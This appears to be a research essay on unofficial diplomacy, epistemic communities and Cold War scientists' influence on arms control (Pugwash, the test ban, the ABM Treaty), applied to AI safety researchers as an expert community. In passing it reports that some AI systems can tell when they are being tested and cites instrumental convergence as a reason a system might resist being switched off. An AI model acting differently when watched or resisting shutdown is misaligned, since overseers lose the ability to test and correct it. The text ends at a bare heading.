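Sometimes an idea begins in government, goes to an unofficial dialogue and then comes back. China cut off direct military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the senior China official on President Biden's National Security Council, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the American side used Track II dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which subjects, then took the ideas back to official channels and negotiated. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the military dialogue at their 2023 summit in Woodside, California.

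If Beran is right, the dialogues' main contribution was information. American officials could learn how Chinese participants reacted to a suggestion the officials already knew about, without making a formal offer that Beijing might reject. Researchers who find an idea in a dialogue's notes and later see it in an official agreement may therefore wrongly conclude that the dialogue invented it.

Beran was well placed to know what the American side did, but hers is the only account of this episode used here. She was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues, so she has an interest in showing they are useful. Both governments may have wanted to resume military talks anyway. Her account is therefore good evidence that officials used Track II deliberately, but weaker evidence that they needed it.

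A drawback of this use is that participants may respond as cautiously as they would in a negotiation if they begin to suspect that a colleague's casual suggestion is really an official proposal.

### Why transfer fails

The simplest reason a dialogue's ideas fail to reach a government is that no official wants them. Paffenholz and Hashem studied unofficial peace efforts in Yemen and Syria, where official talks had stalled. They drew on 31 interviewees and 25 workshop participants who had organised, funded or taken part in official or unofficial efforts. They concluded that attempts to transfer ideas had mostly failed. One participant working on Syria said, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product."

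Carson had the same difficulty when she interviewed the organisers of two Israeli–Palestinian projects, one about Jerusalem's Old City and the other about an international security force that might follow a peace agreement. Both projects had recruited people with close ties to officials. But because the governments were not negotiating, she found it hard to judge whether transfer had succeeded. For years, a proposal that has failed can look the same as one that governments may still take up when conditions change.

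A change of government can remove an interested official even while negotiations continue. Participants who could call a minister may find that her successor doesn't know them or distrusts anyone associated with her. In 2026, some participants in US–China dialogues told KPBS that the Trump administration was less engaged with their work than earlier administrations. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist who takes part in such talks, said they need some support from both governments. He thought the talks could gain time and prepare for official engagement, but could not make up for a lack of leadership.

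Diplomats may also see the dialogue as a rival. Jones explains in Global Brief that officials are wary of outside ideas partly because they don't want their work complicated and partly because they fear losing control of an issue. This is one reason organisers recruit retired senior officials, whom serving officials are more likely to trust. Carson, however, cites an earlier study in which diplomats said they needed private citizens to reach parts of a society where embassies had few contacts.

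An official's public hostility to contact does not always show what the government wants. As British prime minister, John Major told Parliament that talking to the Provisional IRA "would turn my stomach", but Jones points out that Major's government had already begun secret discussions through intermediaries. A researcher who relied on public statements would have concluded that the government did not want contact.

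Finally, participants may be unable to defend an idea at home. In 1995 the American Jewish Committee backed meetings between Israeli settlers from the West Bank and senior Palestinian officials. The meetings were so sensitive that they were code-named "Charlie". Secrecy made it safer to attend, but it would also have made it hard for anyone to argue publicly for what the group had discussed. Paffenholz and Hashem found that women in Yemen and Syria who took part in unofficial talks faced hostility and persecution, including attacks on social media. Such threats can keep people away or leave them unable to speak for a proposal they helped write.

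Ideas sometimes fail to reach officials because of problems in the dialogue itself. People in Yemen and Syria complained of superficial meetings, irregular funding and organisers who did not coordinate their messages to officials. When Paffenholz and Hashem asked about successful transfer, the examples they heard often lacked detail. They recommend that organisers decide what they want to transfer, to whom and how. They also question whether organisers should keep trying to influence an official process that has stopped. A group in that position might do better to work with the public or help another dialogue.

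### Links, demand and the quality of the text

These cases suggest that whether ideas reach a government depends more on personal links and official demand than on the quality of a dialogue's text. In Oslo, the participants were well connected and leaders were looking for a way out. The pipeline forum was helping two official bodies settle an existing disagreement. The Geneva Accord was detailed but lacked official demand.

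Successful cases may understate the importance of quality, however. Organisers usually discard their worst drafts, so officials mostly see texts that are at least adequate. Quality might matter a great deal until a text is adequate and very little after that. Links and demand can also affect quality, because a friendly official may tell the group what kind of proposal would be useful.

Researchers could collect recommendations from many dialogues, including those that governments ignored. For each one, they would record how many participants had recently worked for or advised the relevant office, and whether an official had asked for proposals before the group wrote its text. Specialists who did not know the source would score the recommendation for clarity and feasibility. Three years later, they would check whether the government had adopted it, and whether officials had already planned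 to.

An experiment could more convincingly separate the effect of connections from the effect of quality. A well-connected participant would present a random half of the recommendations in person, and organisers would email the rest. An expert editor would do extra work on a random half of each group. Official demand is harder to randomise, but researchers could record it beforehand and compare recommendations that officials had requested with those they had not.

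The experiment would need many dialogues. If governments adopt 5 per cent of recommendations, a group that makes 40 can expect only two to be adopted, which is too few to compare the four combinations of presentation and editing. Researchers could also count earlier signs of interest, such as an official's request for a second meeting, although many such meetings do not lead to adoption.

If the prediction is right, presenting a proposal in person should help more than extra editing, and officials should adopt recommendations they asked for far more often than unsolicited ones of the same quality. If edited texts sent by email do just as well as texts presented in person, and unsolicited proposals succeed about as often as requested ones, organisers should spend less on building relationships with officials and more on writing better proposals.

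## How expert communities influence policy across borders

Members of an unofficial dialogue usually have to find an official who wants their ideas, but when a problem is technical, officials sometimes seek out the experts. The American political scientist Peter Haas built a theory on this possibility. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) argued that governments do not always know their own interests. An environment minister who hears that refrigerator gases may be thinning the ozone layer can't tell whether the country should want a ban until somebody explains what the gases do. Whoever explains it can influence both what the government wants and how it tries to get it.

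### What the members share

Haas defines an epistemic community as a group whose members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. They set these standards themselves and pursue the policy aim because they think it will make people better off.

Other groups share only some of these things. Members of an interest group may want the same thing without having a common theory of how the problem works. A profession may have a common theory while its members want different things, which is why Haas considers economists as a whole a profession, though the Keynesians among them may be an epistemic community. He also suggests distinguishing epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group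 would carry on.

### From uncertainty to a post in the ministry

Officials are used to guessing what a rival intends, but they have more trouble with problems that require them to understand a physical or social process and what would happen if they interfered with it. Often they don't notice how little they understand until a crisis or a surprising scientific result disrupts their routines. They then turn to experts, who explain the causes, rule out some options as unworkable and may help to draft the policy.

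Some officials consult experts only to get support for a decision they have already made, or to have somebody to blame if it goes wrong. Haas thinks these experts can still steer policy towards goals the officials did not have in mind.

Experts can keep influencing policy after the crisis has passed if they gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, whereas a minister can simply stop asking outside advisers for advice. If members of the same community influence policy from such posts in several countries, the governments' policies may converge. The number of suitable posts was growing when Haas developed his theory. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries established agencies for the environment and natural resources, which needed staff who understood the subject.

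Haas limits his claim to experts' influence on policy and accepts that their consensus may be mistaken. In his account, politics tends to decide the policy when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. Even when experts are united, how far governments follow them depends on the distribution of power between states.

### The Mediterranean

Haas had already studied an example in the Mediterranean. In 1975 most of the governments around the sea, including Israel and several Arab states, adopted an action plan against pollution under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The Barcelona Convention followed in 1976, with protocols on dumping by ships and aircraft and on cooperation in emergencies such as oil spills. Pollution from land was harder to deal with because it came from factories, farms and city sewers, which governments would have to regulate at home. They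 agreed on a protocol for it in 1980.

Some poorer countries were suspicious at first. Algeria's leaders feared environmental controls would hold back its industry. UNEP organised joint monitoring of the sea and gave laboratories in developing countries equipment and training. Local scientists gained data their governments lacked, colleagues abroad, and a higher standing at home. Some went on to advise ministries or work in the new environmental agencies.

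Haas (1989) concluded in *Do Regimes Matter?* that the Mediterranean plan, which governments had already signed, gave these experts power, and that they then turned their governments towards new objectives. The experts used their new posts to promote compliance, and states where they gained posts complied more fully than states where they did not. Algeria, for one, came to support the plan.

Comparing several states gives better evidence than describing a single success, but it doesn't prove causation. A government that had already decided to take pollution seriously might both hire ecologists and comply with the plan. Algeria's case is more persuasive because it initially opposed the plan, although its leaders could have had other reasons to change their minds. Even with full compliance, the sea could have stayed dirty if the rules were too weak.

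The ecologists worked on pollution with several groups of natural scientists who were not full members of their community and did not share all their values or causal beliefs. An epistemic community may therefore need firm agreement among its core members but only partial agreement among its supporters.

*The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes*, a later retrospective by Haas, reports that comparative research had found a powerful role for expert communities in several fields besides the environment. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, the political scientist Mai'a Cross (2013) criticized most of the research for examining one case at a time, usually a group of scientists. Such studies can show how experts influenced a policy, but not how often experts fail to do so.

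### Pressure from abroad

Activists whose government ignores or persecutes them can put pressure on it through allies abroad. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this the "boomerang" in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), their book on transnational advocacy networks. The activists send information to their allies, who publicise it and lobby their own governments or an international organisation, which then put pressure on the activists' government.

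One of the book's cases is Argentina under the military government that took power in 1976. Relatives of people abducted by the security forces got little help from the courts, so they took their evidence to foreign human rights organisations. The United States cut military aid, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights visited the country in 1979. Abductions declined. Foreign pressure probably contributed, but by then the military had also crushed most of the armed opposition that it cited as the reason for the abductions.

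Keck and Sikkink thought campaigns worked best when they concerned bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short causal chain linked the harm to whoever was responsible. The target also had to want something that outsiders could withhold, such as aid, trade or a good reputation. Torture fits these conditions well, but a future AI catastrophe fits them badly because it has no victims yet and experts dispute how a company's decision would lead to the harm.

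The boomerang pattern is weakest where foreign links discredit the group. Pressure from abroad then helps the government portray its critics as agents of a foreign power and attack them without answering their complaint. A 2012 Russian law required organisations that received foreign money and engaged in political activity to register as "foreign agents". A Chinese law that took effect in 2017 put foreign non-governmental organisations under police supervision. The Middle Eastern dialogue groups that depended on Western money had a milder form of the same problem.

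A Chinese researcher who asked American colleagues to lobby Washington against Beijing's AI policy would probably lose whatever influence she had in Beijing. An American who recruited Chinese allies to pressure Washington would face less personal danger but might be no more persuasive. Both countries are also so powerful that outsiders have little they could withhold to pressure them.

An epistemic community can avoid some of this danger because its members can each advise their own government using evidence they all accept, so no foreigner has to make demands. But this works only while officials believe the advice comes from expertise. According to Cross, experts lose authority when their policy goals seem to come from some other motive.

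### Bargaining, framing and cohesion

James Sebenius, who studies negotiation, argued in *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation* (1992) that an expert community ultimately has to exercise its influence through the bargaining in which governments settle their differences, yet Haas had almost no theory of bargaining. Sebenius described such a community as a coalition of "believers" that tries to grow until it can get its policy adopted.

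Suppose two coastal states could build a joint sewage works for 10 million dollars, and each thinks cleaner water would be worth 4 million to it. Together they value the works at 8 million, so they don't build it. Scientists then convince both that the pollution is worse than they thought, and each now values the works at 7 million. The project is now worthwhile, and each state would accept any share of the cost between 3 million and 7 million. The scientists have made a deal possible, but their findings don't determine how the states split the cost. That depends on which state can more easily do without a deal, and a dispute over the shares could still prevent one.

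Haas could accept most of this, since he already says that power limits what experts achieve. He would probably add that without the scientists there would have been nothing to bargain over. The harder disagreement is over what kind of group the experts are. Haas expects them to withdraw when the evidence turns against their policy, so if they keep recruiting allies for it, "coalition" is the better description.

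Karen Litfin objected to how Haas treated the knowledge itself. *Ozone Discourses* (1994) re-examined one of his main examples, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator gases that damage the ozone layer. Litfin pointed out that when governments negotiated the protocol, scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The available research could also support different policies. People who wanted deep cuts emphasised how long chlorine would stay in the atmosphere, while their opponents could point to models that predicted only modest ozone loss.

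Litfin concluded that much depended on how people framed the research for negotiators. She called the people who did this framing "knowledge brokers". Some of the most important were officials at agencies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency, rather than the scientists who had done the research.

Haas's 1992 article contains a partial reply. Haas lists framing an issue for debate among the things expert communities do, and he does not require their members to be natural scientists, so he could count the brokers as members. But if researchers count anyone who frames the evidence successfully as a member afterwards, no case can contradict the theory. To test it, they have to list the members before they know who won the argument.

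Cross wants to revise the theory. She argues that researchers have treated epistemic communities as either existing or not, when they can be strong or weak. Her main hypothesis is that more cohesive communities have more influence. She would measure cohesion by how members are selected and trained, the frequency and quality of their meetings, whether they share professional norms, and whether they share a culture. A community doesn't have to score highly on all four.

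Cross gives the example of member states' ambassadors to the European Union. She finds that they try to persuade one another and then sell the benefits of joint action to their capitals. They do this even though their governments instruct them and can punish disobedience, which should give them reason to bargain hard. She thinks close social ties can help experts overcome disagreements about substance and so become more persuasive to outsiders.

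Haas would readily accept that cohesion is a matter of degree, since he also says that informal networks and institutional ties help hold a community together. He would be more likely to object if good relations began to replace a shared understanding of the problem. A close group that can't agree on what causes pollution can give an uncertain minister little guidance. Cohesion can also come from excluding people who disagree, in which case the group may agree because it has stopped considering some of the evidence.

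### AI safety researchers and the four criteria

By Haas's definition, AI researchers as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community, because they use similar methods but want different things from the technology. Researchers who work on preventing catastrophic harm from AI are a better candidate for an epistemic community.

AI experts come closest to meeting the criterion of shared values. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers, as well as Chinese scientists and the heads of leading AI companies. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have signed longer statements expressing similar concerns. Signing a sentence requires little of the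 signatories, however, and doesn't show what they would give up to reduce the risk.

Agreement on cause and effect is more limited. The best evidence of such agreement is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of human control) and wider effects on society. The contributors therefore share an account of how AI might cause harm, but the report records wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is.

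Surveys show that AI researchers disagree widely about the technology's risks and timing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Opinion on timing had shifted quickly, since a similar survey only a year earlier had put that date at 2060.

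Some experts disagree because they hold different causal theories. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that they tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Many safety researchers use this idea to explain why a system might resist control. Still, 78 per cent of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

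Both surveys included many people who are not safety specialists. The specialists probably agree with one another more than the respondents as a whole do, but a minister who asks "the experts" for advice will hear from the others as well.

People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still support some of the same policies. Suppose a rule would reduce the risk by a tenth. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent expects the rule to reduce it by 0.2 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent expects a reduction of 5 points, which is 25 times as large. Both may favour a cheap safety test, but only the second is likely to accept a long halt to development.

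The field is even weaker on common standards of evidence. Ozone researchers could measure chlorine in the atmosphere and compare results. In AI, the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Some systems can tell when they are being tested. Two researchers can therefore accept the same test result and disagree about whether it shows that a system is safe.

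The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025) offers some evidence that experts share a policy aim. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference behind it. They divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, and identified work on which even competitors would have reason to cooperate. The document gives researchers a common programme of study but doesn't specify what governments should require, and the International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations by design. In October 2025, Bengio and Hinton supported a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met, while other safety researchers were working for companies that were trying to build it.

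AI safety researchers are therefore a loose epistemic community, held together more by common concerns than by agreed evidence or policy. They may still have influence. Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, found that even the American arms-control community was a set of factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. Cross's measures suggest another weakness, which is that the community is probably more cohesive within countries than between them. Safety researchers in San Francisco or London can meet every week, but researchers in Beijing have fewer chances to join them.

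Some researchers have gained government posts. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who had led work on AI alignment at OpenAI, became head of safety at the American institute. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names suggest that the governments wanted to present the work differently, but they don't show that the experts lost influence.

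### When experts should have most influence

If Haas is right, AI experts will influence policy most on questions where they agree and officials are uncertain. Their influence should fall once officials see a question as part of a competition between countries. Ministers will then ask which country is ahead rather than whether a system is dangerous, and may regard advice to slow down as help for a rival.

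Cross gives two reasons to doubt this. She argues that uncertainty is almost constant in international affairs, and that more of it does not necessarily make experts more influential. She also suggests that when threats to national security suddenly increase, governments are more likely to consult security specialists. Competition might therefore help one group of experts while harming another.

Researchers could test these ideas on about twenty narrow questions, such as whether companies should report serious incidents or test whether their systems could help someone make biological weapons. They would follow each question in several countries for three years. At the start, they would survey experts to measure agreement, and ask officials in confidence what they thought each policy would do and how sure they were. Readers who did not know the outcomes would score ministers' speeches and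 policy papers for references to foreign rivals. The researchers would then count the expert proposals each government adopted that it had not already planned.

Experts may agree most readily on proposals that governments would have accepted anyway, so the most useful comparison would follow the same policy questions before and after an event that made only some of them seem like matters of international competition, such as the surprise release of a powerful foreign system. If competition weakens experts' influence, governments should start adopting fewer of the safety researchers' proposals on those questions, even if the researchers agree as much as before. Adoption on the other questions should change little. Uncertain officials should also adopt more proposals than confident ones, and if they don't, Cross's doubt about the role of uncertainty is justified. The comparison should include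 security specialists' proposals, because if governments adopt more of those and fewer of the safety researchers', competition has changed which experts officials listen to without reducing how much they listen to experts overall.

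## Scientists and arms control in the Cold War

Despite the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, scientists advised both governments about nuclear weapons. Organisers of AI safety dialogues cite this precedent, particularly the Pugwash Conferences, more than any other. Supporters credit these meetings with helping to bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, but it is much harder to show that either government signed a treaty because of them.

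### How Pugwash worked

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein and nine other scientists had also signed. It warned that nuclear war could end the human race and called on scientists to meet. Two years later 22 scientists, including four from the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting.

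Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, describe Pugwash as an organisation that prided itself on informality but whose leaders controlled it closely. A Continuing Committee, which at first had five members, chose the venue, programme and guests for its meetings, often inviting people on a colleague's personal recommendation. Nobody could join Pugwash as a member, and one invitation did not guarantee another. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one meeting.

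A conference usually lasted three to five days. Participants circulated papers beforehand and debated them in private under the Chatham House Rule. From 1961 they also split into working groups. The committee set aside small rooms for impromptu meetings and arranged banquets, picnics and walks on the beach. There a scientist could try out an idea on one foreign colleague without the rest of his own delegation listening.

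The Soviet state chose its participants, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Aleksandr Topchiev, who sat on the committee, belonged to the Soviet political elite, while Joseph Rotblat in London and Eugene Rabinowitch in the United States were outsiders whom officials distrusted. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls the result a "paradox of state strength". A Soviet scientist had little freedom to criticise his government but could get an idea to its leaders quickly, while an American could speak freely but had to compete with others for Washington's attention.

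Western governments became more interested in the Pugwash conferences after the 1960 meeting in Moscow. People close to those governments began to attend, including Henry Kissinger and the British government scientist Solly Zuckerman. Some conferences of the early 1960s were therefore closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

The Dartmouth Conferences between Americans and Soviets drew more on writers, business people and public figures than on physicists. Norman Cousins, the American magazine editor who started them, also carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963. His work as a messenger is easier to trace than anything the conference participants did as a group. James Voorhees, who wrote a history of the conferences, suggested looking for indirect influence on the climate of opinion as well as direct influence on policy,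 but opinion can change for many reasons.

### The test ban

Negotiators working on a nuclear test ban had to decide how each side would catch the other cheating. Other countries can detect an atmospheric explosion from far away. An underground test is harder to identify because it shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so the negotiators argued about seismic stations and inspections of suspicious sites.

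This was a good subject for scientists, and nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences discussed it. In a chapter of the Kraft and Sachse volume, the historian Paul Rubinson describes the role of one American participant, Jerome Wiesner. After the 1958 conference, Wiesner told President Eisenhower's science advisers that a ban would not endanger American security. After the Moscow conference, he reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a treaty. He then became Kennedy's science adviser, and later wrote that his Soviet contacts were "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban". He was judging his own work, but his post let him advise Kennedy while the administration was seeking a treaty.

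Evangelista found that the Soviet Foreign Ministry preferred organisations more reliably friendly to communism than Pugwash. Khrushchev overruled the ministry after the physicist Leo Szilard, who had met him and written to him, persuaded him that Pugwash was worthwhile. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that such contacts influenced Soviet policy from Khrushchev's time to Mikhail Gorbachev's, and describes in detail how Khrushchev's position on the test ban developed.

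The clearest example of a Pugwash idea reaching the negotiations is the "black box", a sealed seismic station that would record automatically and need no foreign staff. American and Soviet scientists proposed it together at the London conference in September 1962. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three automatic stations on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year. The scientists probably contributed to this offer, since their proposal was specific and the offer followed within about three months. However, official experts had been working on the same problem since 1958.

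The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States had wanted between 10 and 20 a year and came down to seven, but the Soviet Union would not go above three, according to Science for Peace (1984). Fears on both sides lay behind these positions. American opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviets could reduce the seismic signal of a test by a factor of 300 by setting it off in a huge, deep cavern. If so, a 30-kiloton explosion might look like a 0.1-kiloton one. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* calls the claim exaggerated and describes the Soviets as paranoid about the inspections.

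Unofficial contacts may even have widened the gap, because a listener can mistake an unofficial hint for a promise. In April 1963 Khrushchev complained to Cousins that Americans had led him to believe three inspections would be enough, and said he had persuaded his colleagues on that basis. Kennedy's officials denied making any such offer.

In August 1963 the governments banned tests everywhere except underground. They could monitor compliance from outside each other's territory, so the treaty needed neither black boxes nor inspectors. The negotiators had dropped the ban on underground tests, and the scientists had done their most original work on how to verify it.

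Pugwash may have helped more generally by convincing officials that the other side was serious. But both governments had other strong reasons to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty. They had just come close to war over Cuba, the public was worried about radioactive fallout, and both could go on developing weapons underground. These reasons explain the treaty's timing and limits better than Pugwash does. Pugwash probably contributed most by giving Wiesner and his Soviet counterparts several years of practice in discussing the subject.

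### The argument against missile defence

The scientists who influenced the ABM Treaty had to persuade people to oppose systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Their position seems wrong at first because such systems protect people.

Suppose a country has 200 missiles aimed at its rival, and the rival builds a defence that stops half of them. The first country can restore the original threat by building another 200 missiles. If those cost less than the defence, the rival has spent more, is no safer, and faces twice as many missiles. Each side may also fear that the other will strike first and rely on its defence to stop the weakened retaliation.

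In 1964, American scientists argued against missile defences to Soviet colleagues. The physicist Frank von Hippel writes that they doubted a defence would work against a determined adversary, expected it to cause an arms race, and proposed a treaty to limit such systems. Their listeners included Lev Artsimovich, who ran Soviet fusion research and sat on Pugwash's Continuing Committee. Discussions continued in a smaller Soviet-American group that grew out of Pugwash. Jeremy Stone, an American arms-control campaigner, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*.

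The Soviet leadership was slow to accept the argument for limiting missile defenses. At the Glassboro summit in June 1967, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who angrily rejected it. Kosygin thought defending one's own people was moral and offensive weapons were the problem. Yet five years later his government signed a treaty that allowed each country only two defended sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each.

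Emanuel Adler offered one explanation in a 1992 article on arms control. American strategists and scientists had developed the theory behind the treaty in the late 1950s and early 1960s, partly in a seminar run by Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and attended by Wiesner, Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, who became Kennedy's national security adviser. The theory reached Washington with the people who took posts there, and Moscow partly through Pugwash, which Adler compared to a "switchboard" because it connected people on the two sides. Evangelista pays more attention to what happened next in the Soviet Union, where scientists with access to the leadership could pass the argument on. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since contact between the two sides was of little use unless the people receiving the ideas had influence.

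But Soviet scientists could reach the same conclusion independently. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership in support of an American proposal that neither side build missile defences. He worked in secret and did not attend Pugwash. Anyone with his knowledge of weapons could calculate how cheaply an attacker might overcome a missile defence.

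The treaty also suited both superpowers. The Soviet system around Moscow was of doubtful value, and the United States had started building one that might prove better. By then the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side had to accept permanent inferiority. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists this parity and the economic burden of the arms race among the conditions that made cooperation possible.

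Self-interest probably did more than the scientists to bring about the ABM Treaty. But it doesn't fully explain why Soviet leaders stopped thinking of missile defence as harmless, and the scientists' years of conversation are most likely to have mattered in that change. The case for their influence is therefore somewhat stronger for the ABM Treaty than for the test ban, since both leaders already understood why they might want a test ban.

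In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant in Pugwash, made much larger claims for it in an assessment for the Academy of Sciences. He credited its proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban, the ABM Treaty and the convention against biological weapons. He was reporting to the institution that supported Soviet participation, so he had reason to be generous. When Evangelista presented the document, he also quoted a more cautious passage, which says only that governments later examined several of the proposals and used them in working out treaties. The archives have not settled the matter. After working in them, Evangelista told an interviewer that they held less than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

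Some of the best evidence that Soviet scientists had absorbed the argument comes from after the treaty. When President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme in 1983, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about such systems. The Soviets were reminding the Americans of an argument that Americans had brought to them almost twenty years earlier. Stone drafted the reply, which was that the Americans had not changed their minds.

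### Distrust at home

The argument against missile defence spread while the American Pugwash group was losing favour in Washington. Eaton was part of the reason, because he was a friend of Khrushchev's, publicly defended cooperation with the Soviet Union and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. In a report the following year, Senator Thomas Dodd called the conferences "communist conclaves" and portrayed the American participants as dupes.

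The group stopped taking Eaton's money in the early 1960s and found little other funding. In 1963 it approached about thirty foundations, and more than twenty turned it down. Its leaders estimated that they needed $50,000 a year, but they usually managed on about half that. By 1967 a fundraiser had gone back to Eaton to ask for $10,000. Other donors also made demands. According to Rubinson, representatives of the Ford Foundation had earlier wanted to replace the group's leaders with more "reliable" people, but the foundation paid for the next conference even though the leaders were not replaced.

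Dodd's report did little harm while Kennedy was president, but Lyndon Johnson feared being called soft on communism and did not want scientists shaping foreign policy. In September 1964 Wiesner and a colleague asked for the president's usual greeting to a Pugwash conference in Czechoslovakia. Bundy refused after a State Department official warned him that a message might hurt Johnson in an election year.

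A press release from the same conference made things worse by reporting that one working group had unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, complained that the conference had endorsed Soviet policy, and later threatened to withdraw the government's sympathy. Bernard Feld, who led the American group, faced the autonomy dilemma at the next conference. He wrote in private letters that he had taken a more "establishment" attitude there than he would have liked because he thought Washington was testing him.

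Another American diplomat, Foy Kohler, thought the Americans agreed to such statements to give the Soviets some "bacon" to bring home. If so, both delegations accepted the public statements so that they could talk privately. The Soviets needed something to show their government, and the statements hurt the Americans' credibility with theirs.

Pugwash's leaders liked to say that scientists shared a common language and could put national loyalties aside for a few days. Rotblat claimed that participants represented "nobody but ourselves". Kraft and Sachse call these beliefs myths, since delegates often defended their own governments and Soviet delegates came with instructions. But they think the myths were useful in giving scientists a reason to attend and to keep coming back after an argument.

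Governments used the Pugwash meetings for their own purposes. Moscow saw them as a way to promote its peace proposals. The State Department sent no official representative so that it could disown the results, but it discreetly briefed the American participants. Alvin Weinberg, an influential American physicist, thought Pugwash was most useful as a sounding board for ideas that were not yet official policy. Some ideas that historians find in Pugwash discussions may therefore have started in government.

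Participants disagreed about what the conferences had achieved. In 1967 Richard Garwin, a physicist who often attended, wrote that they had "accomplished almost nothing", but conceded that they had educated some very important people.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1986 scientists went beyond giving advice and collected some of the evidence that governments had been arguing about since the 1950s. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet underground tests on 6 August 1985 and, according to Physics Today, extended this moratorium through 1986. The Reagan administration kept testing and argued that nobody could reliably verify a complete ban.

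That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told von Hippel that his country would let a foreign group put seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already campaigning for a joint project at both countries' test sites. Velikhov and von Hippel brought the interested scientists together in Moscow in May 1986, according to an article Cochran co-wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the NRDC agreed to work together, and by July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan.

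Velikhov was vice-president of the academy and advised Gorbachev, so he could get access that no foreigner could. Others did much of the daily work. Cochran recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that Mikhail Gokhberg, a scientist at the academy's Institute of Physics of the Earth, mainly ran the Soviet side.

The stations were useful because the strength of a seismic signal depends on the rock it passes through. American experts had been estimating the size of Soviet explosions from a distance, using assumptions about the geology of Kazakhstan. In September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet partners set off three large chemical explosions near the test site to find out how sensitive the three stations were and how well high-frequency waves travelled through the region. They knew the size and position of each explosion, so they could check the recordings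 against them. A sceptical official could examine the same data without having to trust a Soviet scientist or an environmentalist.

The project did not verify a test ban. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during its tests. The results did not persuade Reagan to stop American tests either. But in 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in an official joint experiment.

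It is hard to say how much the scientists contributed to this change. Gorbachev already wanted to appear open, and in September 1986 his government accepted military inspections under the Stockholm Agreement. Many observers give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War and consider the activists' influence negligible, a view that Evangelista rejects. At the least, the project showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners operate scientific instruments near its most secret sites, which Khrushchev had tried to avoid by offering sealed boxes. The Americans' presence and their recordings are direct evidence of this.

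### A profession that could regulate itself

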